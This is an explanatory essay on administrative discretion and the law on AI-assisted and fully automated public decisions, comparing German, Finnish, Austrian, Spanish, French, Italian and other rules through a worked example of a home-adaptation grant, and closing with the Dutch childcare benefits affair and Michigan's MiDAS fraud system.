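# Administrative Discretion in AI-Assisted Public Decisions

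## How legal norms leave public bodies room to decide

Administrative discretion is the freedom that a law gives a public body to choose among several lawful outcomes in a particular case. A public body is any authority that holds decision-making power under public law, such as a ministry, an agency or a municipality. These bodies decide on benefits, building permits, visas, taxes and fines, under laws that leave them varying amounts of room to decide. Some laws fix the result once the official has established the facts. Others require the official to judge whether a loosely worded condition is met, or let the official choose the result.

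Software now does part of this work by sorting and scoring applications, summarising files, recommending results and drafting letters. Lawyers call a decision AI-assisted if an official adopts it after an AI system has done any of these things, and fully automated if it is issued without a human appraising the individual case. Few legislatures have written administrative law for either. Wolswinkel (2022), in *Draft Comparative Study on Administrative Law and the Use of AI*, collected reports from 24 member states of the Council of Europe, the European human-rights organisation, and found little legislation on automated decisions and even less on AI. Where there are no statutes, courts fall back on the general principles of administrative law, which developed around human officials and the room to decide that norms leave them.

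### Conditions and consequence

A norm that empowers a public body usually has two parts. The conditions describe the situation in which the body can act; the consequence describes what it must or may then do. An invented city ordinance will serve as the example from here on:

> The city may pay a resident up to €8,000 to adapt their home if their income is below the limit in the annex and an impairment substantially restricts their daily life.

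Suppose a resident with severe arthritis wants to replace her bathtub with a level shower and asks for €6,500.

The income condition leaves the city no room to decide. If the resident's income is above the limit in the annex, the city must refuse. If the ordinance also said that the city "must pay €8,000" to everyone below the limit, the whole power would be a bound power, meaning that the law fixes the only permitted outcome once the facts are known. Bavaria's building code works this way. The authority must issue the permit if the project conflicts with none of the public-law rules that the authority has to check. Applying a bound power can still take work. Someone has to find out what the resident earns, and lawyers may argue at length over whether a one-off severance payment counts as income, but that question has one correct answer, which a court can give.

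"Substantially", by contrast, requires judgement. No annex says how many stairs, falls or hours of help make a restriction substantial, so the official has to weigh the resident's pain, her other rooms and the help she has. If the courts of this invented city accept any defensible judgement, the city has a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*), which is room to judge whether a vague or technical condition is met, with only partial review by the courts. A vague word does not create this margin on its own, because the courts may keep the final say on its meaning.

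The words "may" and "up to" give the city discretion. Even if it accepts that the resident is poor enough and restricted enough, it can pay nothing, €3,000, or the full €6,500, but it cannot exceed the €8,000 ceiling. *Ermessen und Ermessensfehler*, a teaching handout by Markard, explains that German lawyers distinguish between discretion over whether to act at all (*Entschließungsermessen*) and discretion over which of several possible measures to take (*Auswahlermessen*).

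Drafters signal discretion with a fairly small set of words. BLLV (2020), a Bavarian teachers' association explaining school regulations to its members, lists "kann" (can), "darf" (may), "ist berechtigt" (is entitled) and "ist befugt" (is authorised), along with phrases such as "do what is necessary". It gives the example of a rule that lets a head teacher excuse staff from some conferences, for instance when they teach at several schools. German drafters also use "soll" (should), which binds the public body in ordinary cases but lets it depart from the rule in unusual ones, so discretion comes in degrees.

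The words are not a reliable test, however. An English rule of evidence provides that a court "may refuse" evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair. Legal Action Group's *Issues of judgment*, a passage from a practitioners' text, reports the judicial view that a court which has found this much unfairness cannot logically "exercise a discretion" to let the evidence in. Once the condition is met, the choice that "may" appears to give is gone. The same could happen in the city if it read "substantially" as "so badly that she cannot manage without the grant", because little would be left to decide under "may".

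*Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) gives a hypothetical with the same structure, except that the authority chooses among measures instead of setting an amount. A health authority that discovers rotten fruit at a vendor's must choose the best of three options: closing the shop, imposing a fine or publicising the matter in the local paper. No law defines "rotten", so the inspector must first judge whether the fruit is rotten and then choose the sanction. The judgement about the state of the fruit is separate from the judgement about the best response, and an error in one is not an error in the other.

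### What "discretion" means

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) defines a discretionary power as one that leaves an authority "some degree of latitude as regards the decision to be taken", so that it can choose, from several legally admissible decisions, the one it finds most appropriate. The recommendation does not bind states, but the Council of Europe restates the definition in its later handbook for administrators. The latitude in this definition concerns the decision, which means the consequence. An official who finds the arthritis "substantial" normally claims to have got the answer right, rather than to have picked the more appropriate of two lawful answers. On a strict reading, then, the margin of assessment falls outside the definition, although many lawyers call both "discretion".

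Kenneth Culp Davis, the American administrative lawyer whose *Discretionary Justice* (1969) started much of the modern debate, defined discretion by the power officials have in practice. Under his definition, officials have discretion wherever the "effective limits" on their power leave them free to choose between courses of action, including doing nothing. Davis used "effective" to include choices that are of doubtful legality, or plainly illegal, but that nobody stops. A caseworker who leaves applications from one neighbourhood in a drawer has discretion under Davis's definition but not under the Council of Europe's. Conversely, an official whose working conditions take away a choice that the law gives has discretion in law but very little in fact. Neither definition is wrong, but they describe different things, so an argument about how much discretion an office has will not be resolved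 if one side means the legal room to choose and the other means the practical room.

Davis also wrote the most quoted line on the subject, "Where law ends, discretion begins", which *A Brief Introduction of the Puzzle of Discretion* reproduces. In the same sentence, he adds that discretion may bring beneficence or tyranny, justice or injustice.

The legal philosopher Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, compares discretion to the hole in a doughnut, an open area that exists only because a belt of restriction surrounds it. Saying that someone has discretion is therefore incomplete without saying under which standards and in relation to which authority. Dworkin distinguishes two weak senses of the word and one strong sense. In the first weak sense, an official has discretion because nobody can apply the relevant standard mechanically, as when a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five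 most experienced men on patrol and it is hard to tell who they are. In the second, the official merely has the final word, and no higher officer can reverse the decision. In the strong sense, the superior has set no standard on the point, as when the sergeant may pick any five men. Even then, people can criticise him for a stupid or malicious choice, but not for disobedience.

Dworkin drew the distinction to criticise the theory that judges legislate freely once the rules run out, but it also fits the ordinance quite well. "Substantially" gives the city discretion in the first weak sense, because applying this standard takes judgement. If the courts accept any defensible answer, the city also comes close to having the final word. "May pay up to €8,000" looks like strong discretion.

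Whether the city's discretion is strong in Dworkin's sense depends on what counts as law. If the purpose of the ordinance, equal treatment and proportionality are binding standards, the city is never as free as the sergeant who may pick anyone. A resident can complain that the city broke the law by paying her neighbour and not her, while no soldier on that patrol could make a similar complaint. German law takes this view. Mohr Siebeck's *Ermessen der Verwaltung* (2025), a supplement to an administrative-law textbook, defines discretion as room to decide with final responsibility, and adds that purpose and legal limits confine it. The usual term is *pflichtgemäßes Ermessen*, discretion exercised according to duty. Dworkin's strong sense then describes only the choices these standards leave open, such as, perhaps, whether to pay €6,000 or €6,500 for the shower.

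### Where different legal systems draw the line

German law separates the two kinds of room most sharply. *Scope and limits of the margin of appreciation exercised by administrative judges* (2025), a conference speech on the website of the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht), defines discretion as weighing the circumstances of the case to choose the legal consequence. A margin in judging whether a norm's conditions are met needs its own justification, because the constitution's guarantee of effective legal protection calls for full judicial review of law and facts. German courts accept such a margin for marking examinations, for some decisions of expert or pluralistic bodies that take no instructions, for certain economic, social or political forecasts, and in regulation and planning. The Federal Constitutional Court added another ground for limited review in 2018, in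 a dispute over wind turbines and birds of prey. When a norm requires a scientific judgement that science has no accepted method for making, courts check only whether the authority's assumptions are tenable.

None of these lists includes mere vagueness. A German court would therefore probably decide for itself whether arthritis "substantially" restricts the resident's life, unless the ordinance assigned that question to, say, an independent medical panel. The margin of assessment in the example is specific to the invented city and its courts, and authorities in Cologne may not have it.

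The Italian and Spanish traditions approach discretion through expertise. Italian lawyers distinguish the weighing of public interests from *discrezionalità tecnica* (technical discretion), in which an authority applies specialist knowledge that allows more than one defensible answer. Spanish law adopted that idea and, as Covilla describes it, placed it within a German framework of conditions and consequences. Spanish writers still disagree over whether an indeterminate condition has a single right answer or several that an authority can lawfully adopt. If there is only one, a court can decide whether the inspector who called the fruit rotten was right.

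French law contrasts *pouvoir discrétionnaire* with *compétence liée* (bound power) and uses the word *appréciation* freely, both for judging facts and for choosing measures. For example, the French version of the Council of Europe's *Recommendation n° R (80) 2* (1980) has "latitude d'appréciation" where the English text has "latitude".

EU law uses the word "discretion" for even more situations. Covilla identifies three, in which a norm allows the Commission to act once certain conditions hold, a decision needs a prior technical assessment, or the norm describes the consequence so generally that several outcomes fit. Hofmann, writing on discretion and delegation in EU law, distinguishes between discretion concerning the limits of what the legislature has delegated, the input that the decision-maker has to take into account, and the possible outcomes. Courts generally review questions about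 the limits in full, since an authority that could define the extent of its own power would have no effective limits.

English judges have used the term "discretion" loosely. In what Legal Action Group calls its "wide and looser sense", it covers any exercise of judgment, including judgment on issues of fact and degree. The House of Lords considered a case similar to the home-adaptation example in *Moyna* (2003), where a disability benefit depended on whether the claimant could prepare a cooked main meal. Lord Hoffmann held that when a standard is this imprecise and involves several factors, there will be cases in which a reviewing court cannot call either answer a legal error. This gives decision-makers something like a margin of assessment, though he did not use that term.

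American law traditionally contrasts discretion with the "ministerial" act, which an officer must perform in a prescribed manner when certain facts exist, whatever the officer thinks of it. *What is considered discretion when it comes to discretion?*, from the legal-research vendor Alexi, quotes this definition from a California appeal court's 1984 decision in *Hudson Properties*. Federal courts also long deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutory words, until the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide what such words mean, although a statute can still expressly delegate a choice to the agency. In this respect, American law has moved somewhat closer to the German position.

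ACA-Europe, the association of the EU's supreme administrative courts, prepared a seminar on the subject in 2023 and named how to identify discretionary power in each case as one of the most ambiguous points. A researcher who compares "discretion" across countries, or who tests officials in one country and generalises to another, has to check which meaning of the term applies in each.

The margin of appreciation of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg differs from the German *Beurteilungsspielraum*, although English translators often use the same phrase for both. The Strasbourg court grants its margin to a state. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht speech traces it to subsidiarity, the idea that national decision-makers are in principle better placed than an international judge to assess whether a restriction of a human right is necessary. Its width depends on the right and the aim at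 stake, whether the question allows an objective answer or belongs to morals and custom, whether European states have reached a consensus, and increasingly how carefully the national authorities weighed the interests. According to the speech, German administrative courts have no such margin of their own when they take Strasbourg's case law into account. If the resident challenged a refusal in Strasbourg as a breach of her right to private life, the state could rely on its margin there, but the caseworker could not rely on it before the city's own administrative court.

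### Why legislatures leave room, and what limits it

Legal norms leave public bodies room to decide partly because nobody can write a rule for every case in advance. Covilla cites the impracticality of regulating everything public authorities do, and the experience and knowledge that allow officials to judge a case in its context. The council that wrote the home-adaptation ordinance could not list every combination of illness, floor plan and family. It could have saved itself trouble by paying a flat €4,000 to everyone with a certain medical certificate, but it would then have paid people who need no shower and refused people who need one but have the wrong certificate. Discretion also has a constitutional basis, at least in Germany, where Mohr Siebeck treats it as an expression of the administration's independence under the separation of powers. Legislatures probably often use open wording,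 too, to end a political dispute without settling it.

The Council of Europe recommendation lists the limits that apply whenever a public body uses its discretion. The city must pursue only the purpose for which it holds the power, so it cannot use the grants to move tenants into buildings it wants to fill. It must consider only factors relevant to the case, such as whether the resident's landlord will tear down the house next spring, and not whether she has criticised the mayor. It must avoid unfair discrimination between applicants. Under the principle of proportionality, it must keep a proper balance between the harm a decision does and the purpose it serves, so it cannot refuse the whole €6,500 because one estimate arrived two days late. It must also decide within a reasonable time.

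A city that handles hundreds of applications will want an internal guideline, for example that it normally pays 80 per cent of the cost. Under the recommendation, the authority should apply such guidelines consistently "while at the same time taking account of the particular circumstances of each case". It should make them public or disclose them on request, and give reasons if it departs from them to someone's disadvantage. Consistency can conflict with attention to each case, because a guideline is no help if officials make an exception for every circumstance, but it replaces their discretion if they never make one. Common-law courts call it fettering when an authority unlawfully gives up its discretion by applying a policy without considering the individual case. Officials can give up their discretion in the same way by following an AI system's output.

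German law requires an authority with discretion to exercise it in line with the purpose of the authorisation and to stay within the legal limits of that discretion. This rule appears in both Bavaria's *Art. 40 Ermessen*, published on the state's law portal, Gesetze Bayern, and Section 40 of the federal Administrative Procedure Act. Mohr Siebeck's *Ermessensfehler* (2025) sets out for students three errors that authorities can make in exercising discretion.

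Non-use (*Ermessensnichtgebrauch*) occurs when a body has discretion but weighs nothing, usually because it wrongly believes that another office has bound it. A caseworker commits this error by refusing the shower because "the housing department says no grants for rented flats" when the ordinance contains no such rule. It is an error even if the refusal would have been lawful had the caseworker considered the case.

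A public body exceeds its discretion (*Ermessensüberschreitung*) when it chooses a consequence that the norm does not provide for, or one outside the norm's limits. A payment of €9,000 is a simple example. The constitution also sets limits, so a refusal that is disproportionate or violates a fundamental right is an excess of discretion even if the ordinance does not prohibit it.

Misuse (*Ermessensfehlgebrauch*) occurs when a body knows it has a choice and stays inside the permitted range but reasons badly. It may overlook relevant facts, bring in irrelevant considerations, or give one aspect the wrong weight. Mohr Siebeck gives the example that a public employer may not transfer a civil servant as a punishment. According to the list of German rulings in University of Texas School of Law's *Administrative Law*, an administrative court in Cologne held in 1980 that a discretionary decision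 is unlawful if it rests on incorrect facts, or on facts that the authority left unclear on essential points. An official who never opened the occupational therapist's report on the arthritic resident would be misusing her discretion, whatever amount she awarded.

Any of these three errors makes a decision unlawful, but a decision that is merely unwise is still lawful. A court that finds an error in a refusal will usually order the body to decide again instead of awarding the money itself, because a second, properly reasoned decision might also be a refusal. The exception is when only one lawful decision is left, which German lawyers call a reduction of discretion to zero. Suppose the city has granted the full cost to every applicant in comparable circumstances, has money in the budget, and has no reason to treat this resident differently. Equal treatment then requires the city to pay, and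 the court can order it to do so. The statute still uses the word "may", but in this case the power has become a bound power. Whether a power is discretionary can thus depend on the facts of the case and the city's past practice as well as on the statute.

### Three kinds of system in the example

Researchers and officials call very different systems "AI". In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) propose five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. They separate classes where a technical difference changes what officials, auditors or citizens can do, such as inspect the logic or contest a result. For questions of discretion, three classes are enough, distinguished by where the system's standard comes from.

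In a system of fixed rules, people write the standard in advance as program code. This works well for the income condition. The program fetches the resident's income, compares it with the limit, and also blocks any payment above €8,000. But even a correct rule can give the wrong result if the data is unsuitable. If the program uses last year's tax record, it will reject someone who stopped earning after a stroke in January. Rystrøm and colleagues give a similar case from unemployment benefits, in which a neutral cut-off of six months' continuous unemployment may disadvantage women who took maternity leave. The word "substantially" is harder to turn into code. The programmers need a stand-in, such as a care grade of three or more, or a points table for stairs, bathing and dressing. The program will apply the stand-in consistently, but the programmers decided what counts as substantial before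 this resident applied. The same is true of the amount if the program takes it from a table.

A statistical prediction system learns its standard from data. The city could train a model on several thousand closed files, and it might give the arthritic resident a 78 per cent probability of approval. That figure estimates how often officials approved files with similar recorded details. It is evidence about past practice, including past mistakes, and becomes a judgement about her daily life only if somebody treats it as one. The model could instead predict the likely cost of the conversion or the risk of a fall within two years, which would bear on the amount or the urgency. It has no sensible use for the income condition, because the tax office already has a record of her income. Wolswinkel notes that developers often do not specify the weights in advance, so the model may separate applicants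 by legally irrelevant or prohibited features. He also reports the objection that such systems sort people into groups with shared characteristics, while an administrative decision should take account of the particular person.

Covilla sees a place for prediction in discretionary work that already consists of finding correlations, such as deciding which fruit vendors to inspect or how to roster transport staff. This seems right for those tasks, because an official without a model would also be guessing from patterns. The home grant involves less of such work, since an official can go and find out whether a particular woman can get into her own bathtub.

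Generative language models produce text in response to text. Their standard comes from general training on very large collections of writing and from the instructions and documents the city supplies. They can therefore work on the part of the file that the other two kinds handle badly: the therapist's report, the resident's letter, the photo captions and the landlord's objections. For this case, a model could summarise the medical evidence, compare it with the ordinance and earlier decisions, propose that the restriction is substantial, suggest €6,500, and draft the letter with reasons. It could also do the arithmetic on the income condition, although a fixed rule does that more dependably and leaves a clearer trace. An agentic version could also carry out steps by itself, such as asking the resident for a missing payslip or entering the payment in the accounts. Covilla would have such models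 complement the officials by handling drafts and routine parts. However, a model can write a well-reasoned refusal for the same file on which it has just written a well-reasoned grant, so a draft that mentions purpose, need and proportionality does not establish that anyone has weighed them.

Each kind of system can assist an official or decide the case alone. Wolswinkel calls this distinction between supportive and determinative systems somewhat artificial in practice, because an official who lacks the time or expertise to question the output may simply adopt it.

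## Laws that forbid or allow fully automated discretionary decisions

European legislatures and courts differ on which decisions a program may issue without an official appraising the case. Germany's general rule excludes decisions made under discretionary powers, while Finnish law excludes cases that need a person's appraisal. An Austrian bill and rulings in France and Italy accept that an authority can exercise its discretion in advance, by writing down how it will choose, and have a program apply those rules. The same application for a level shower can therefore be suitable for automation in one country but not in another.

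### Germany's general rule and its three relatives

Most German authorities work under the Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, VwVfG) or a state law close to it. Section 35a, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and "weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum besteht" (neither discretion nor a margin of assessment exists; text from Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Bavaria's building permit, for example, is a bound power, but under a rule like § 35a a program could issue it only if the legislator also opened the procedure to automation.

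Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, a country chapter in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, trace the rule to a 2016 act in which the federal legislature automated tax assessment. The legislature then added provisions on automation to the two other procedural codes, for general administration and for social benefits, because German legislators try to keep the three codes parallel. According to the parliamentary materials, § 35a is meant to confirm that fully automated administrative acts exist, to warn against careless use, and to let the legislature choose suitable procedures, rather than the offices whose work automation would reduce. Legislators have used the option sparingly, and the main examples are broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration.

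The provisions in the other two codes do not mention discretion. Section 155(4) of the Tax Code allows tax offices to assess tax by program "provided there is no reason for the individual case to be processed by officials". Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code (SGB X) attaches the same condition to decisions on social benefits. In tax cases, such a reason exists if the risk-management software flags the return, if an official picks it out for a random check, or if the taxpayer asks for an official's attention in a special section of the form.

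The missing reference to discretion matters more in social law than in tax law. Section 155(4) covers tax assessments, where the law usually fixes the result, while § 31a covers administrative acts under the Social Code generally, including benefits that an office "can" grant. Read literally, § 31a would let a program decide on such a benefit whenever nothing about the case called for an official. A narrower reading, which would require an official for discretionary decisions, is probably better. German social law gives applicants a right to have discretion exercised according to duty, and the need to weigh something is itself a reason to involve an official. This limit depends on interpretation under § 31a, whereas the text of § 35a expressly excludes discretionary decisions from full automation.

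Bavaria has the loosest rule. Article 5(2) of its Digital Act of 2022 contains none of § 35a's restrictions. Authorities must have their decision-making algorithms "regularly checked for their appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness", and they must offer non-digital advice, information and hearings, with contact details that people can easily find. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer infer that Bavarian authorities have more room to automate. However, Article 40 of the state's procedure act still limits their discretion. A program that gave every applicant the same amount whatever their circumstances could comply with the Digital Act and still produce decisions with an error of discretion.

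### Cases on the German borderline

The line in § 35a between decisions that may and may not be fully automated follows the limits of judicial review, which differ from the limits of what a computer can do. German courts review the application of most vague terms in full, so a norm with a vague condition and a fixed consequence gives a bound power. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of "prevailing public interest" (*überwiegendes öffentliches Interesse*). Whether such an interest prevails can be very hard to judge, but in law there is one right answer and the authority has no discretion. Some scholars would like to read § 35a as also barring full automation where a norm uses such terms, and others add an unwritten requirement that the measure be simple. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer regret that the legislative history does not support the wider reading.

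Slightly oddly, § 35a can exclude full automation of an easy decision but not of a difficult one. If an ordinance provides that the city "may" pay a grant and the city has always paid €4,000, § 35a by its wording excludes full automation, although a spreadsheet could handle the decision. If the ordinance provides that the city "must" pay €4,000 to anyone whose impairment "substantially" restricts daily life, and the courts review that word in full, § 35a does not exclude full automation, although a program is quite likely to misapply the word. The only remaining barrier is the need for a separate legal provision, so the protection depends on legislators recognising which bound powers are difficult to automate.

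Internal guidelines create another borderline case. If a city always pays 80 per cent of the cost, equal treatment requires it to do the same for the next comparable applicant, so having an official repeat the choice can seem pointless. The argument against automation is that officials must still look for exceptions, while a program detects only the unusual features it was programmed to detect. This objection is strong where applicants describe their needs in their own words, and much weaker for a decision such as a reduced parking fee that depends on two entries in a register.

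German scholars also consider automation potentially lawful where discretion has shrunk to zero. But an official normally has to look at the budget, earlier grants and the applicant's situation to find out that no choice remains, and by then has already appraised the case. The exception is therefore useful mainly when a whole group of cases has only one lawful outcome, for instance after a court has held that a city must pay everyone in a certain position.

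Germany has long used automated measures of this kind. Legal writers class a traffic light as a general administrative order issued by a machine, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer put variable motorway speed limits, which an algorithm sets in real time, in the same class. Road authorities have discretion over whether to restrict traffic, and they exercise it in advance by fixing how the signs respond to congestion and weather. Few drivers would want an official to assess each change. But a speed limit applies to everyone on the road, while a grant concerns one person, who can point to circumstances of her own that the rule did not foresee.

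### What follows from a breach, and the plan to rewrite the rule

German law distinguishes between an unlawful decision, which takes effect unless someone challenges it in time, and a void one, which has no effect. If an authority automates a bound decision without a legal provision that permits it, most of the scholars that Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite consider the decision unlawful but not void. They treat § 35a as a procedural rule. Under § 46 of the same act, a breach of procedure does not lead to annulment if it obviously made no difference to the result, which is often the case with a bound power. § 45 does not list this defect among those an authority can cure afterwards, so the authority has to run new proceedings and issue a new decision.

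Automating a decision that requires discretion or a margin of assessment is more serious, because the decision then breaches § 35a, is also wrong in substance, and may be void. If the law leaves a choice and the program weighs nothing, the error is one of non-use, meaning that the discretion was never exercised. However, the ban is a default. The VwVfG gives way to special legislation, so parliament could allow a program to make a particular discretionary decision by saying so in the statute on that subject. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer therefore treat § 35a mainly as a caution to the legislator.

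The federal government now plans to change the VwVfG. Its *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), a progress report on a reform programme, announced a bill for the last quarter of 2026. In November, Politico obtained the Interior Ministry's draft. Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* quotes the draft's sentence "Ein Verwaltungsakt kann vollständig durch automatische Einrichtungen erlassen werden" (an administrative act can be issued entirely by automatic means). This sentence repeats the opening words of § 35a but omits the two conditions that follow them. Each authority would decide for itself whether to automate and would no longer need a special provision.

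The draft replaces the ban on fully automated discretionary decisions with the test from tax and social law, which allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Exceptions include cases where the applicant gives reasons for requesting closer examination, cases that seriously affect fundamental rights, and complex balancing decisions. Presse Augsburg does not list simple discretionary decisions among the exceptions, so the draft would probably allow programs to make them. Authorities would have to install controls such as risk-management systems, but the draft does not specify their design. The ministry expects the whole reform, which also covers deemed approval of permits, to save the administration €226 million a year at first.

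The cabinet was due to adopt the draft VwVfG bill on 2 December 2026. It passed other measures that day, and the bill was expected in cabinet the following week, according to *Bürokratieabbau*, an article on the stock-market site Aktiencheck that relies on Reuters. Parliament would then have to vote on it. The government has been more cautious about migration. Its bill on AI in migration offices lets authorities train models on application data and compare doubtful statements with public internet sources. According to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Bundeskabinett*, the bill leaves the legal assessment and the final decision in each case to human caseworkers.

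### Finland divides the decision

Finland's parliament added rules on automated decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act in 2023, after the parliamentary ombudsman's office and the Constitutional Law Committee had objected that authorities were automating without an adequate basis in law. Under § 53e, an authority may decide a matter automatically if, by its own prior assessment, nothing in the matter requires case-specific consideration (*tapauskohtainen harkinta*), or if an official has already evaluated the circumstances that do. The decision must follow from processing rules that people have written in advance on the basis of the law, so a system that learns its decision criteria from data cannot make the decision.

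Under this model, a matter that involves discretion can still be partly automated. An official can decide the part that needs judgement while the program checks the remaining conditions, calculates the amount and issues the letter. The test also covers judgement about whether conditions are met, which § 35a covers only when the courts grant the authority a margin of judgement. It would therefore include the vague terms that trouble German scholars.

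Its weak point is that the authority decides beforehand which circumstances call for appraisal, and an understaffed office has an interest in finding few. The official who records that a restriction is "substantial" may also never see the resulting amount, or the combination of answers that makes a refusal look harsh. Finnish law requires that people be able to ask the authority for a review, and a program may not decide that request.

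### Austria's bill accepts discretion fixed in advance

Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act (AVG) has required a human to approve every written decision, and the government proposes an exception in a new § 18a. It released a draft for consultation in March 2026, according to a summary from the Austrian Parliament (2026), and then introduced the bill in parliament as number 539.

An authority could use full automation only in matters where a regulation or special statute allows it. The highest authority responsible for the subject would normally make the regulation, but if it has not done so, the deciding authority could designate matters itself. The matter must be suitable (*geeignet*) given the facts, the legal questions and the state of the art. According to the Austrian Parliament's explanatory notes to the bill (*Erläuterungen*), the clearest candidates are mass procedures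 largely determined by statute, in which officials mostly check documents or form entries against the legal conditions.

The notes then differ from § 35a. Under them, discretion and room to judge vague terms do not rule out full automation from the start ("stehen der vollständig automatisierten Erledigung jedoch nicht von vornherein entgegen"). The drafters rely on legal writers who accept automation where the administration can fix in advance, for example by regulation or internal decree, how it will use its discretion. The drafters think that where decisions have a simple structure, an authority can work out the types of case beforehand and program the answer to each. The law would thus ordinarily apply to what German scholars treat as a borderline case.

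The bill also defines full automation fairly broadly. A decision counts as fully automated if a program generated its content and no official checked and confirmed it before it went out. This holds even if the authority makes random checks or an official entered the data that started the process. The old rule of human approval still applies if an official thoroughly examines a program's draft before adopting it. The bill allows learning systems, but the authority would need enough information to predict their results and would first have to run a documented test phase. The authority generally could not let a system keep changing how it reaches its results.

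In return, the person concerned can file an objection (*Vorstellung*), which cancels the automated decision even if it was lawful, and a human must then decide the case again. The authority must publish which matters it automates, mark each decision as fully automated and summarise it in plain language. It can also correct its automated decisions on its own initiative within two months.

Austrian sanctions also differ from German ones. If no regulation or statute allows the matter to be automated, the program's output never becomes a decision. If the authority skipped the test phase or failed to publish the required information, the decision exists but is unlawful, and it becomes final unless the person affected objects. An Austrian authority would face a harsher consequence than a German one for lacking a legal basis, but it could obtain that basis more easily.

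One objection to the bill is that it postpones the consideration of unusual circumstances to a stage that many people never reach. Under § 18a, the office would often consider departing from the standard answer only if the applicant objects, and someone who receives a reduced grant may not know that the office could have paid more. The plain-language summary reduces this problem if it mentions that possibility, but the bill's general duty to summarise the essential content may not ensure that it does. In Germany only the legislature can open a subject to automation, whereas in Austria the office that wants the savings could sometimes do so alone. However, a regulation and the list of automated matters are public, while a guideline that caseworkers follow without thinking may be unpublished and hard to get rid of.

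### Spain, France and Italy

Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 defines automated administrative action as an act that an authority carries out entirely by electronic means and "en la que no haya intervenido de forma directa un empleado público" (in which no public employee has directly intervened). The authority must determine in advance which bodies are responsible for specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control, and which body is responsible for the act if someone challenges it. The article does not mention discretion. Catalonia's 2010 procedure law is narrower and allows only acts that a program can adopt using objective criteria and parameters.

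The Spanish government's 2021 Charter of Digital Rights reserves discretionary decisions to humans unless legislation provides for automated ones with adequate safeguards. The Charter is not legally binding, so a court could not annul a decision merely because it conflicts with the Charter. Its rule is closer to Germany's default than to a prohibition, because legislation can make exceptions.

In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a law that widened the cases in which an authority may base an individual decision solely on an algorithm. Senators argued that the administration was giving up its power to assess individual situations and leaving the rules to machines that might rewrite them. The Council disagreed. It held that the law only allowed the administration to assess a person's situation through an algorithm, according to "règles et critères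 définis à l'avance" (rules and criteria defined in advance) by the body responsible for the processing, and did not permit decisions without a legal basis.

The Council accepted this because the law set several limits. The decision must mention the algorithm, and the authority must explain on request how it works in general. The person must have an administrative appeal in which the authority may no longer rely on the algorithm alone, and the algorithm may not process sensitive data. The Council added that the authority must be able to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the program treated the person. A system that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision, but French law does not exclude discretionary decisions from full automation as such.

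Italian judges reached a similar position, without a statute of this kind, in disputes over teachers whom an algorithm had assigned to posts far from home. In ruling 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State praised automation for standardised procedures that use data that are certain and involve no discretionary appraisal. It held that an authority cannot hand its discretion to the software and must exercise it when designing the tool, which has to provide a defined solution for every possible case. In ruling 8472 of December 2019, the court found no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion, and it repeated this in ruling 881 of February 2020. But the court required that people be able to know and understand the rule, that the algorithm not discriminate, and that a human be able to check, confirm or reject the result. The last condition comes close to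 excluding full automation. Italy's AI law of 2025 also confines AI to a supporting role in public decisions.

These models differ mainly on whether a body that writes rules for a whole class of cases has exercised its discretion in each of them. The French Council said that it has, within limits, and the Austrian government takes the same view. Section 35a is based on the assumption that it has not.

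### Two powers that were harder to classify than they looked

All the models that rely on bound powers depend on the assumption that lawyers know which powers are bound. The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows the risk in this assumption. Parents received advances towards the cost of childcare, and the tax authority recovered them when a parent could not prove entitlement. If a parent had failed to pay or document a small part of the costs, the authority treated the whole entitlement as lost and demanded the full sum, which could run to tens of thousands of euros. The statute on income-related benefits provided that the recipient owed the amount "in zijn geheel" (in its entirety). For years the authority and the country's highest administrative court read these provisions as leaving no choice.

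On 23 October 2019 the same court, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, reversed its position. It held that the provision established what the parent owed but did not oblige the authority to recover all of it, so the authority had to weigh the consequences for the parent. The court also accepted that parents who had paid part of the costs could keep a proportionate share of the benefit. Parliament had not changed the relevant words, so the power that everyone had treated as bound had presumably always included discretion.

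Under a rule like § 35a, a legislature could in good faith have let a program make these recovery decisions in 2018, and each decision would have had a substantive flaw that nobody had yet recognised. Keeping humans in charge would not have been enough to prevent this, since officials and judges applied the strict reading for years. But a program would have made the mistake harder to find, because no caseworker would have had reason to ask whether the law really required this result for a particular family. The Finnish test would have worked slightly better if the authority had honestly asked which cases called for appraisal, but an authority that believes it has no choice will probably conclude that none do.

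In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported and decided by itself whether the claimant had committed fraud. It could create a discrepancy by spreading someone's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so that the person seemed to have worked while claiming benefits. The system then sent a short questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. If the claimant did not answer in time, or ticked the wrong box, the system recorded fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and could seize wages and tax refunds.

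The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement up to August 2015 and reversed 20,965 of them, about 93 per cent. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have received too much money by mistake.

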